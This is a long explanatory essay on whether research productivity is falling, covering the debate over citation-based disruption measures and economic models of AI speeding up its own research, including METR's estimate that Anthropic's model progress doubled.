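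This argument matters more for the next century than for the next few decades. The United Nations expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s, and the number of researchers could grow for even longer. Jones stresses that there are talented people in China, India and many other places who never had the chance to do research, and that discrimination has kept women out of it in some countries. He also considers whether AI could replace human researchers, in which case progress would no longer depend on population.

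### Why research productivity falls

Falling research productivity has three main explanations. The simplest is that researchers have already made the easy discoveries. They can discover something like the structure of DNA only once, and if they try the most promising ideas first, the remaining ones will be worse on average.

The economist Benjamin Jones blames what he calls the burden of knowledge. Newcomers have to learn what earlier researchers discovered before they can add to it, and every discovery gives the next generation more to learn. They can study for longer, which leaves them fewer years for research, or specialise more narrowly and work in bigger teams. Jones found all of these trends among inventors. On this account, there may be as many good ideas as ever, but people must train for longer before they can find one.

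Other people think that institutions have become worse at research, as *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (Works in Progress, 2022) argues. Industrial laboratories did much of the most important work in the mid-20th century, but universities now employ far more of the talent. American universities had 80,000 teaching staff in the 1930s and have over 1.5 million today. Academics compete for citations whether or not their work is useful, and some studies find that they spend nearly half their time applying for grants. High housing costs also keep people out of the cities where researchers learn most from each other.

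*What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) describes the same disagreement in American policy. The White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities for the slowdown, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make. The essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts that returns to research have fallen but disputes that a shortage of ideas is the cause.

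The growth equation can't show whether ideas are getting harder to find or institutions are getting worse. Economists often multiply its right-hand side by a term for how effective research is in general. If institutions get worse, this term falls, and anyone who treats it as constant will conclude that ideas have become harder to find. But the size of the decline limits how much institutions can explain. If grant applications went from taking none of researchers' time to taking half, productivity would fall only twofold. An 18-fold fall would still leave a factor of nine to explain, and the estimate of β for chips would drop only from 0.19 to 0.15. Chip companies also don't fund most of their research with academic grants. Poor institutions are therefore a more plausible explanation for slow progress in university science than for the growing research effort needed to sustain Moore's law.

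The explanations also differ in how much AI could help. It seems best suited to easing the burden of knowledge, because a language model trained on the literature of many fields can explain an unfamiliar one to a researcher in minutes. That would help researchers reach the frontier sooner, and might let one person do work that now takes a team of specialists. AI could also write grant applications, but Works in Progress compares grant competitions to auctions in which every bidder pays. If that comparison is right, applicants may spend the time they save on more applications. Where researchers have already made the easy discoveries, AI could only search for the harder ones faster or more cheaply, as a tool or by replacing researchers.

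### Objections to the measures

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether exponential growth should be the benchmark. A researcher who adds the same absolute amount each year contributes a shrinking percentage, but hasn't obviously become less productive. This objection is strong for chips, where density rose more than three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so the number of transistors added per researcher rose by a factor of nearly 200,000. It fails for the economy as a whole, because a β of 3 means that even absolute gains are getting harder. And however a researcher's productivity is measured, whether exponential progress can last depends on how much research effort it takes to sustain.

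Total factor productivity may also be a poor measure of ideas. Jones notes that it fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, although people there clearly still knew how to make things. He attributes the fall to less efficient use of labour and capital. If similar changes affected American figures, the estimate of 3 for the economy's β could be far from the true value. Transistor counts and crop yields avoid this problem because they are physical quantities.

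Data from individual companies are harder to interpret. Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity there too, but Works in Progress cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that companies keep only about 2% of the value of their innovations. If that is right, a company's growth is a poor guide to how much its research achieved. Companies may also count as research some spending that was never meant to produce anything new.

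Works in Progress also argues that ideas can run out in one field without becoming scarce overall. Musicians make less new progressive rock than they did in the 1970s, but they have since invented other genres. Similarly, engineers who can't fit more transistors on a chip may find other ways to improve computers. This resembles the argument that S-curves succeed each other, and is a good reason not to generalise from Moore's law. But the benefits of new fields should show up in figures for the whole economy, where the estimated β is 15 times as high as for chips. Unless total factor productivity misses most of those benefits, new fields have not made up for the decline of old ones.

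In *Ideas aren't getting harder to find*, the psychologist Mastroianni (2022) rejects this view entirely. He describes a research assistant who worried that "all of the easy ideas have already been done", admits to having had the same fear, and tells readers they can still discover things. Nobody in this debate denies that, but Bloom and colleagues argue that discoveries now take more work. An idea can also look easy because someone has already had it, so researchers' impressions are weak evidence for either side.

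*Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* states the most important qualification in its title. Research productivity fell for most of the 20th century, but Moore's law continued because companies kept hiring researchers. Falling productivity makes continued progress more expensive, but it doesn't show whether anyone will fund it.

### The dispute over disruptive science

Other evidence for a slowdown comes from citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published an analysis in Nature of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, which found that both had become much less "disruptive" since the middle of the 20th century. Their measure, the CD index, is higher when later work cites a paper without also citing its references, a sign that the paper may have made the older work obsolete. If F later papers cite the paper but none of its references, B cite both,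 and R cite its references but not the paper itself, the index is (F − B)/(F + B + R), which runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose eight later papers cite the paper but none of its references, two cite both, and ten cite only its references. The index is (8 − 2)/20, or 0.3. A paper that lists no references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because B and R must be zero.

Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that papers with no recorded references caused most of the decline. The 2023 study's data included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruption score of exactly 1, but a bug in the plotting software left them out of the charts. Most of these works had no recorded references, and the proportion of such works fell over time. When Holst and colleagues removed all works with a score of 1, the decline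 almost disappeared for papers and shrank considerably for patents. They then checked the original documents for 100 papers and 100 patents recorded as having no references, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did have them. This suggests that much of the apparent decline in disruption came from better record-keeping.

Nature published a version of this critique in August 2026, with a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026), where several of the critics work, announced that correcting the errors removes almost the entire decline. The comment's title, "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption", is more cautious. Vincent Ginis, who led the research, said the research doesn't show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

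In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) argue that the critics used bad data. They report that a fifth of the works they could classify in the critics' main database were not research. The database included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Web of Science, the database used for the 2023 result, contained 48 of the 100 papers the critics had checked, and had the references for 45 of those. Park and colleagues also argue that some papers with no references, such as Dennis Gabor's on holography, really did take research in a new direction.

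A decline still appears when papers without references are excluded. In the critics' database, the average paper fell 15.5 percentile points in the disruptiveness ranking between 1945 and 2010. In the original data, a statistical model that allows for missing references gives a fall of 0.082 on the index, nearly as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. The fall is less dramatic than that comparison makes it sound, because most papers score close to zero and a small change in the index moves a paper a long way up or down the ranking. Both sides can therefore be partly right. Missing references seem to explain most of the fall in the average score, and a smaller decline among ordinary papers remains. Doubts about the quality of the critics' database don't fully answer their argument, because they also found the effect of the perfect scores in Web of Science.

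Other critics think that the index would fall even with perfect records. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that it declines because the growing literature contains more papers that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself. If the number of such papers rose from ten to thirty in the example above, the score would halve to 0.15, although the paper hadn't changed. Petersen and colleagues' corrected figures suggest that disruptiveness may even have increased between 2005 and 2015, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*. Park and colleagues respond that a version of the index without R also declines. When they shuffled the citations at random, that version stayed flat, so the growth of the literature alone doesn't seem to produce the trend.

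It is less clear that the index measures innovation at all. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, consider its basic assumption reasonable. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, disagree because they think the index ignores that citation is a complex social practice. Curry (October 2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, reported that the dispute was not fully resolved but a compromise might be emerging.

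Even a perfect index wouldn't measure a shortage of ideas, because the share of disruptive papers can fall while their number rises. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says that breakthroughs still happen but make up a shrinking share of a growing literature. If the number of papers grew tenfold while the share of disruptive ones halved, there would be five times as many disruptive papers as before. A falling share would fit with Bloom and colleagues' finding that each researcher contributes less, but the case for rising research costs doesn't depend on it. Park and colleagues also cite several studies that found disruptiveness increasing in young or fast-changing fields, including AI and fetal surgery. One would expect this if each field starts with its own supply of easy finds and gradually uses them up.

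## The case that AI will speed up its own research

If ideas keep getting harder to find, steady progress takes more and more researchers, and in the long run their number can't grow faster than the population. AI could remove that limit. A company that wants twice as many human researchers has to find and train them, but it can double its AI researchers by running the same model on twice as many chips. Every new model also makes all of them better. People who expect progress to speed up think AI will soon do most of the research on AI, and later much of the research in other fields.

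The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reply that an explosion might not follow, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last, or because the machines could run short of something they need.

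The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. If human effort grows by 4% a year, AI's contribution would grow by about 2,000%, or 21-fold, each year. If AI now does one-hundredth as much research as people do, it would do about a fifth of today's human total after one year, more than four times that total after two years, and more than 90 times after three.

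They conclude that AI would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. In the growth equation with a β of 3, a century of 1% annual growth requires research effort to rise about 20-fold. Fitting that century into ten years means progressing ten times as fast throughout, so effort would have to reach about 200 times today's level. If researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that λ is only 0.5, effort would have to reach about 2,000 times today's level. Even that would take only two and a half years of 21-fold annual growth, starting from the point where AI does as much research as people.

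This forecast assumes that AI can replace researchers, not just assist them, and that current trends continue until it does and afterwards. According to the paper, training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, algorithms need a third as much compute each year for the same performance, and later stages of training add another threefold gain, by Anthropic's informal estimate. These figures are rough, and the 90% interval for growth in training compute from 2022 to 2024 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year.

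The calculation also assumes that research needs only thinking, which MacAskill and Moorhouse don't believe is true in every field. They expect the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI research falls in between, because its experiments run on computers but need a great many of them.

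### How the feedback loop works

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the supply of compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It differs from full automation, because AI could do all the research and progress could still slow down. It is also weaker than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in a finite time.

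Their model relies on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If AI models that are 1% more capable find new algorithms 0.8% faster, the elasticity of discovery with respect to capability is 0.8.

In the first feedback loop, existing algorithms can make new ones easier to find, because researchers build on them, or harder, because the easy improvements have already been made. The elasticity of this loop in the growth equation is 1 − β, which is 0.8 for chips and −2 for the whole economy. Both values are below one, so a fixed number of researchers produces a falling growth rate.

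The second loop runs through the models. Better algorithms produce more capable models, and more capable models find better algorithms. Let a be the elasticity of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency, and b the elasticity of discovery to capabilities. The strength of the loop is a × b, and acceleration sustains itself if the two loops add up to more than one:

(1 − β) + a × b > 1

This simplifies to a × b > β. AI's help with research has to outweigh the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

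If the total is below one, the growth rate falls as the technology improves, and progress fizzles out. If it is exactly one, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's loop, in which better computers help engineers design better computers. If it is above one, growth keeps getting faster.

For example, suppose β is 0.7, a is 0.5 and b is 0.8. The first loop contributes 0.3 and the second 0.4, for a total of 0.7. Every time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by 19%. If AI becomes much better at research and b rises to 1.6, the total is 1.1 and every doubling raises the growth rate by 7%.

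These elasticities can change, so acceleration that sustains itself this year may not do so next year. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Other improvements have low limits. If a program uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency on that chip.

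Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without getting much better at most other work. Progress on AI benchmarks would then speed up while the wider economy hardly changed.

A slower loop runs through the economy. More capable models earn more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make the next models more capable. This is already happening at AI companies, and it can push the loops' combined feedback above one even when the research loops alone can't. How long it can last depends on the supply of money, power and data.

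### How strong the loop is now

To estimate the strength of the research loops, Cunningham and colleagues measured capabilities in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They found that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them. They think it has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

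The 15% threshold means that each ECI point takes about 15% more research than the one before. Suppose the index starts out rising by 14 points a year, with a fixed amount of compute and a fixed number of human researchers, and that doubling research productivity doubles the rate of progress. The time needed for further gains would then be:

| Gain in research productivity per ECI point | First 14 points | Next 14 points | 14 points after that |
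|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 17 months | 37 months | 78 months |
| 15% | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 20% | 9 months | 5 months | 3 months |

At 9%, AI makes researchers more than three times as productive over the first 14 points, but they would need to be seven times as productive to keep progress steady, so it slows by half. At 20%, the time per point shrinks so quickly that the index would reach infinity after about 21 months. Since that is impossible, some limit would have to stop the acceleration before then.

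The difference between a slowdown and an explosion is therefore a few percentage points, and the data are not good enough to measure the gap precisely. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute AI companies use to run models that do research. They also relied on engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps, which can be too high or too low. Their 9% figure makes it more likely than not that the loop was too weak in September 2026, but it is a poor basis for predicting 2028.

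### Research speed at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on AI's contribution to research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic had improved its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

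Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

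METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. Although the doubling itself is measured by a published index, METR relied largely on its own judgement to attribute most of it to AI.

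If AI did cause the doubling in the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through both more training compute and better algorithms. If each normally supplies half the growth and compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra, who is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment, puts the likely speed-up from AI at 2.5 to 3 times. She widens the range to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about how much overall progress sped up and how much of that AI caused.

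Better algorithms also require experiments. Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, so progress depends on the square root of each. Under that assumption, improving algorithms two to three times as fast without extra compute takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate of the labour needed by now to about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

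Cotra's figures don't show that acceleration is already self-sustaining, although she says that a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on METR's data, reports that Anthropic's index has recently risen by about 29 points a year. If AI made researchers ten times as productive over a year in which the index rose by that much, each point raised their productivity by about 8%. If it made them twelve times as productive, each point raised it by about 9%. Both figures are close to the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues and well below 15%. The true figure could be lower, because AI was already helping researchers in October 2025 and because labour is only one input to research. The comparison is rough, since it treats Anthropic's index and the ECI as equivalent, but it suggests that research could become twice as fast without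 the loop being strong enough to sustain itself.

Anthropic's compute also kept growing that year, so METR's study of how fast the company improves its models in practice does not show whether acceleration would sustain itself if compute stopped growing.

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra believes it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

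The speed-up surprised several specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz also reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Benjamin Todd, whom he quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that its Claude models would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how hard METR looked for them.

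### What the loss data add

Since February 2026, OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. Cotra and Denain based this on 13 models released since GPT-3.5, leaving out an unreleased model on OpenAI's chart.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model with a loss of about 0.76 then began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These small drops in loss are real gains in prediction. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to giving the right token an average probability (geometric mean) of 37%, 0.91 to 40%, and 0.76 to 47%.

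OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, or about 50%. At the recent pace, that would take about five or six months from GPT-6.2 Astra's release in November 2026. The company also thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027. OpenAI has an interest in its forecasts being believed, but its data show that pretraining has recently improved much faster than before.

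The loss data can't show that AI did the research. It's also unclear why capabilities haven't accelerated nearly as much. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises an explanation METR proposed on 5 December, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text they produce while working on an answer. OpenAI measures loss without any such reasoning, but models can use a lot of it on the difficult questions in capability indices. A model could therefore be much better than its predecessor at predicting text but gain less from thinking for longer, and so score only a little higher on the indices.

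METR calls this a hypothesis and says the note received less review than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, the fall in loss may overstate how much more useful the new models are for research. The gains could also arrive later, once developers learn to make the new models reason as effectively as the old ones.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a METR assessment of public models, and the rest of its title is a warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". This matters because finding out whether the feedback loop has crossed the threshold requires measuring both capabilities and their effect on research.

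### Other explanations for the speed-up

OpenAI may simply have released a backlog of delayed improvements. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before 2026. The loss curve bends around March 2026, the approximate date of a model codenamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then caught up with several larger training runs.

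gw's backlog explanation fits OpenAI's data well. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.15, or 0.04 a year. If gw is right, that average predicts future progress better than the faster rate of 0.156 a year, and the curve should flatten again once the backlog is gone. Anthropic's loss curve could help test this, because a backlog at OpenAI would not make another company's models improve faster. Kaplan, who published the curve, notes that loss can be used to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, so another year of data from both companies would be informative.

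Anthropic's acceleration could be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI saw a year earlier, rather than the result of AI agents helping with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor, but not until late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speed-up to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much.

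These accounts predict different trends in Anthropic's index. If Anthropic had a late, one-off gain, the index should keep rising in a straight line at the new rate. If AI is improving AI and the feedback loop is getting stronger, the line should bend upwards. One year of data is too little to tell which is right. METR's claim that AI is the main cause counts against nostalgebraist's explanation, but the evidence for it is not public.

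Much of the apparent acceleration may also come from one model, Mythos, which Anthropic may have trained with an unusually large amount of compute. The writer Ramez Naam was sceptical of claims of acceleration based on Mythos. Anthropic may also tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own index compared with Epoch AI's.

Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a jump at Mythos and no change in the underlying rate, but he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out because they continue the faster trend. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos, the slope afterwards was still 1.63 times as steep as before. The most reasonable reading of the public data seems to be that progress became faster, though part of the doubling was probably a one-off jump.

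### What could stop the acceleration

Tom Davidson, who built an early formal model of AI speeding up its own research, divides this feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he previously believed, because a moderate rise in capabilities brought a large increase in labour. He also thinks the third stage is stronger, because reinforcement learning made progress easier than he had expected.

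He changed his mind less about the second stage, where a shortage of compute for experiments could hold researchers back. If experiments took up half of a project's time and couldn't be sped up, the project would finish only twice as fast even if AI did everything else instantly. Cotra estimates that algorithms have been improving two to three times as fast, which suggests that the share of research time that can't be sped up is at most a half, and perhaps only a third.

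Davidson argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, which he has seen some economists defend. He still thinks a bottleneck at five or ten times the old speed is plausible, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". The supply of compute for experiments also grew during the period METR studied. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A company could therefore free up little extra compute for experiments by making fewer big training runs.

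Another objection is that some algorithms bring large efficiency gains only at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of four in one of 10²⁵. If compute stopped growing, researchers would no longer get the larger gains from such discoveries. Estimates of algorithmic progress from a period of fast-growing compute would then be too high.

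This affects what Davidson calls r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. In simple models of fully automated research with fixed hardware, progress accelerates if r is above one and slows if it is below. Estimates of efficiency growth range from threefold to tenfold a year. If research inputs grow threefold a year, r is between 1.0 and 2.1, so at the low end even a modest correction could change whether progress accelerates in these models.

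Davidson replies that the correction is small if companies measure progress over short periods. In his example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have improved 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company should test the new algorithms with the 2025 amount of compute. The old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, so the real gain is 2.5-fold.

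With these numbers, the correction lowers r by about a quarter, because growth rates depend on the logarithms of the gains. Progress would still accelerate if r were 2 before the correction, but it would slow down if r were 1.2. Davidson believes that companies measure progress every few months, which would make the correction smaller. He asks them to publish the data needed to check this, but until they do, his answer depends on a guess.

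Companies or governments could also decide to slow down. Kaplan argues that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight. Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits to pretraining loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Models could still improve in other ways under such limits. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that the ECI scores of open-weight models at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as those of the leading open models. If the most advanced models behave in the same way, a cap on loss would at most halve the rate of progress.

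### Faster progress could end sooner

Over several decades, a stronger feedback loop might change the timing of progress more than the total amount. Faster research finds improvements sooner, which leaves fewer to find later. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to reach the pretraining loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. If algorithms could still improve by a factor of a million, they would reach that limit in about 15 years at the same pace.

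With self-sustaining acceleration, algorithms could improve a million-fold in a year or less. Davidson charts what might happen after AI takes over all research on AI software while the hardware stays the same. When r is above one, progress rises steeply within five to eight months, on a scale that extends beyond a million-fold. With or without self-sustaining acceleration, the million-fold gain would be complete before 2046, so comparing only the algorithms of 2026 and 2046 would not show whether almost all of it came in the first year.

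Nobody knows how much more efficient algorithms can become. Human learning offers one point of comparison. If the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, as Kurzweil estimated, twenty years of learning take about 10²⁵ operations. xAI used about 40 times as many to train Grok 4. If the efficiency of algorithms grew 2.5-fold a year, AI would learn as efficiently as a person in four years. But estimates of the brain's computing power differ by several orders of magnitude, and there is no reason to think that people learn as efficiently as physics allows.

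Once algorithms neared their limit, AI could improve only as fast as its hardware and data. Even then, the world would have an enormous supply of AI research labour for other fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, in which AI produces a century of progress in a decade, depends on those fields having a century's worth of discoveries left to make.

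## Whether the number of possible inventions is limited

People who expect progress to slow mostly think of possible inventions as a fixed supply, like oil in the ground, which more researchers would only use up sooner. But one invention often makes others possible, and people who expect progress to continue or speed up mostly think the supply grows as people invent things.

### New ideas from old ones

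The economist Martin Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, modelled research on the work of plant breeders, who cross existing varieties to get better ones. In his model every new idea is a combination of old ones, and a successful combination becomes an ingredient for more. For example, Thomas Edison tried thousands of materials as lamp filaments before he found one that worked, and other inventors could then use the light bulb to make desk lamps and headlights.

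A ideas can form A(A − 1)/2 pairs, so ten times as many ideas make about a hundred times as many pairs. Matt Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example that starts with 100 ideas, or 4,950 pairs. If 1% of pairs are useful, testing them all produces 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas contain 6,076 untested pairs, and the process repeats. Clancy assumes each test costs $1 million.

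| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The sixth round would cost about 7% of America's 2020 GDP, and the seventh more than seven times that GDP. From then on, the number of pairs hardly matters, because nobody could afford to test more than a small part of them. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, not our capacity to come up with them.

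Progress then settles into steady exponential growth. Finding a useful idea takes 100 tests on average, so it costs $100 million. If useful ideas raise output in proportion to their number, and a fixed share of output goes to research, the number of useful ideas found each year is proportional to the number that already exist. *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) treats research spending as a choice instead of a fixed share of output, and finds that steady growth is possible but not guaranteed. A country that starts with too little capital may stop doing research and stagnate, however many ideas it has left to test.

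All of this assumes that the success rate stays at 1%. If complicated ideas are harder to combine than simple ones, the rate will fall over time, and Weitzman showed that growth can then stop. If combining ideas gets easier, growth can explode. His model is a good reason to think we won't run out of things to try, but it doesn't show that enough of them will work.

### Evidence from patents and drugs

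Researchers can count combinations of technologies in American patents because examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analysed these codes for patents from 1790 to 2010. The number of codes grew exponentially until about 1870 and much more slowly afterwards. The number of different combinations kept growing in step with the number of patents, and about 60% of new patents used a combination that had never appeared before. Inventions also became more complex, with the share of patents that had only one code falling from nearly half in the 19th century to about 12% today.

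There are about 161,000 technology codes, which make 13 billion pairs. The patent office granted 390,000 patents in 2019. At that rate, granting one for every pair would take 33,000 years, not counting combinations of three technologies. Most of those patents would be worthless. Youn and colleagues give the example of a toothbrush that makes espresso. The slowdown in new codes may also partly reflect how examiners divide up technology, since a truly new invention can fit into an existing category.

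Chemistry has clearer building blocks. Most drug molecules contain functional groups, small clusters of atoms that largely determine how the molecule behaves. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) found that 79% of new patented anti-allergic drugs between 1990 and 2010 combined known groups in a new way, while 13% contained a group that no earlier drug in the data had used. The share containing a new group fell over time. In a growth model fitted to these data, growth without recombination would be 80% lower at first and would eventually fall to zero.

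In both patents and drugs, new building blocks became rarer but new combinations didn't. That suggests progress can continue for a long time with the building blocks we already have. But counting combinations doesn't measure how good they are, and the data include many compounds that never became treatments. Among the drugs that entered clinical trials, Teng found that investors responded more strongly to those with a new functional group, and that later patents cited them more.

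### The best of many draws

A light bulb is valuable because it is better than a candle, not because it adds a second source of light. Samuel Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) accounts for quality by treating each new idea as a random draw from a fixed distribution of possible techniques. People use only the best technique found so far, so a draw matters only if it beats all the earlier ones.

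Such records become rarer as research goes on. After K draws, the chance that the next one is the best yet is about 1/K, because each draw is equally likely to be the best. That is 1% after 100 draws and 0.01% after 10,000, whatever the distribution. How much better each record is than the last depends on the distribution's upper tail, or how quickly ideas become scarce as we look for better ones.

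Suppose the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−θx). Among K draws, the expected number above x is K × e^(−θx). The best draw lies roughly where this number falls to one, which is at x = (ln K)/θ. The quality of the best idea therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws.

In a Pareto distribution, which has a much thicker tail, the chance of exceeding x is x^(−β). The same steps give x = K^(1/β). The table compares the two with a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, in which nothing can be better than 1.

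| Number of draws | Best draw, exponential (θ = 1) | Best draw, Pareto (β = 3) | Best draw, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 100 | 0.999999 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 1,000 | 0.999999999 |

With the exponential distribution, each thousandfold increase in draws adds 6.9 to the best result. The first increase doubles the best result, and the second raises it by only half. So even if the number of draws grows exponentially, technology improves by a constant amount each year, and its percentage growth rate falls. With the Pareto distribution, each thousandfold increase in draws multiplies the best result by ten, so exponential growth in draws produces exponential growth in technology.

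Kortum chose the Pareto distribution because it explained why American inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, although the number of researchers had risen enormously and productivity had kept growing. In his model, each record takes more draws than the last but improves on it by the same percentage on average. A steady flow of patents can therefore produce steady growth, as long as research effort keeps rising.

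His β plays the same role as the β in the growth equation, which describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1, the two models are the same. This makes it possible to check whether research works like random draws. With a Pareto tail, half of all records beat the previous one by a factor of at least 2^(1/β). For the whole economy, where β is about 3, that factor is a plausible 1.26. For chips, where β is 0.2, it is 32. Chipmakers have raised transistor density in small, regular steps and never 32-fold at once, so they can't simply be drawing ideas at random from one large pool.

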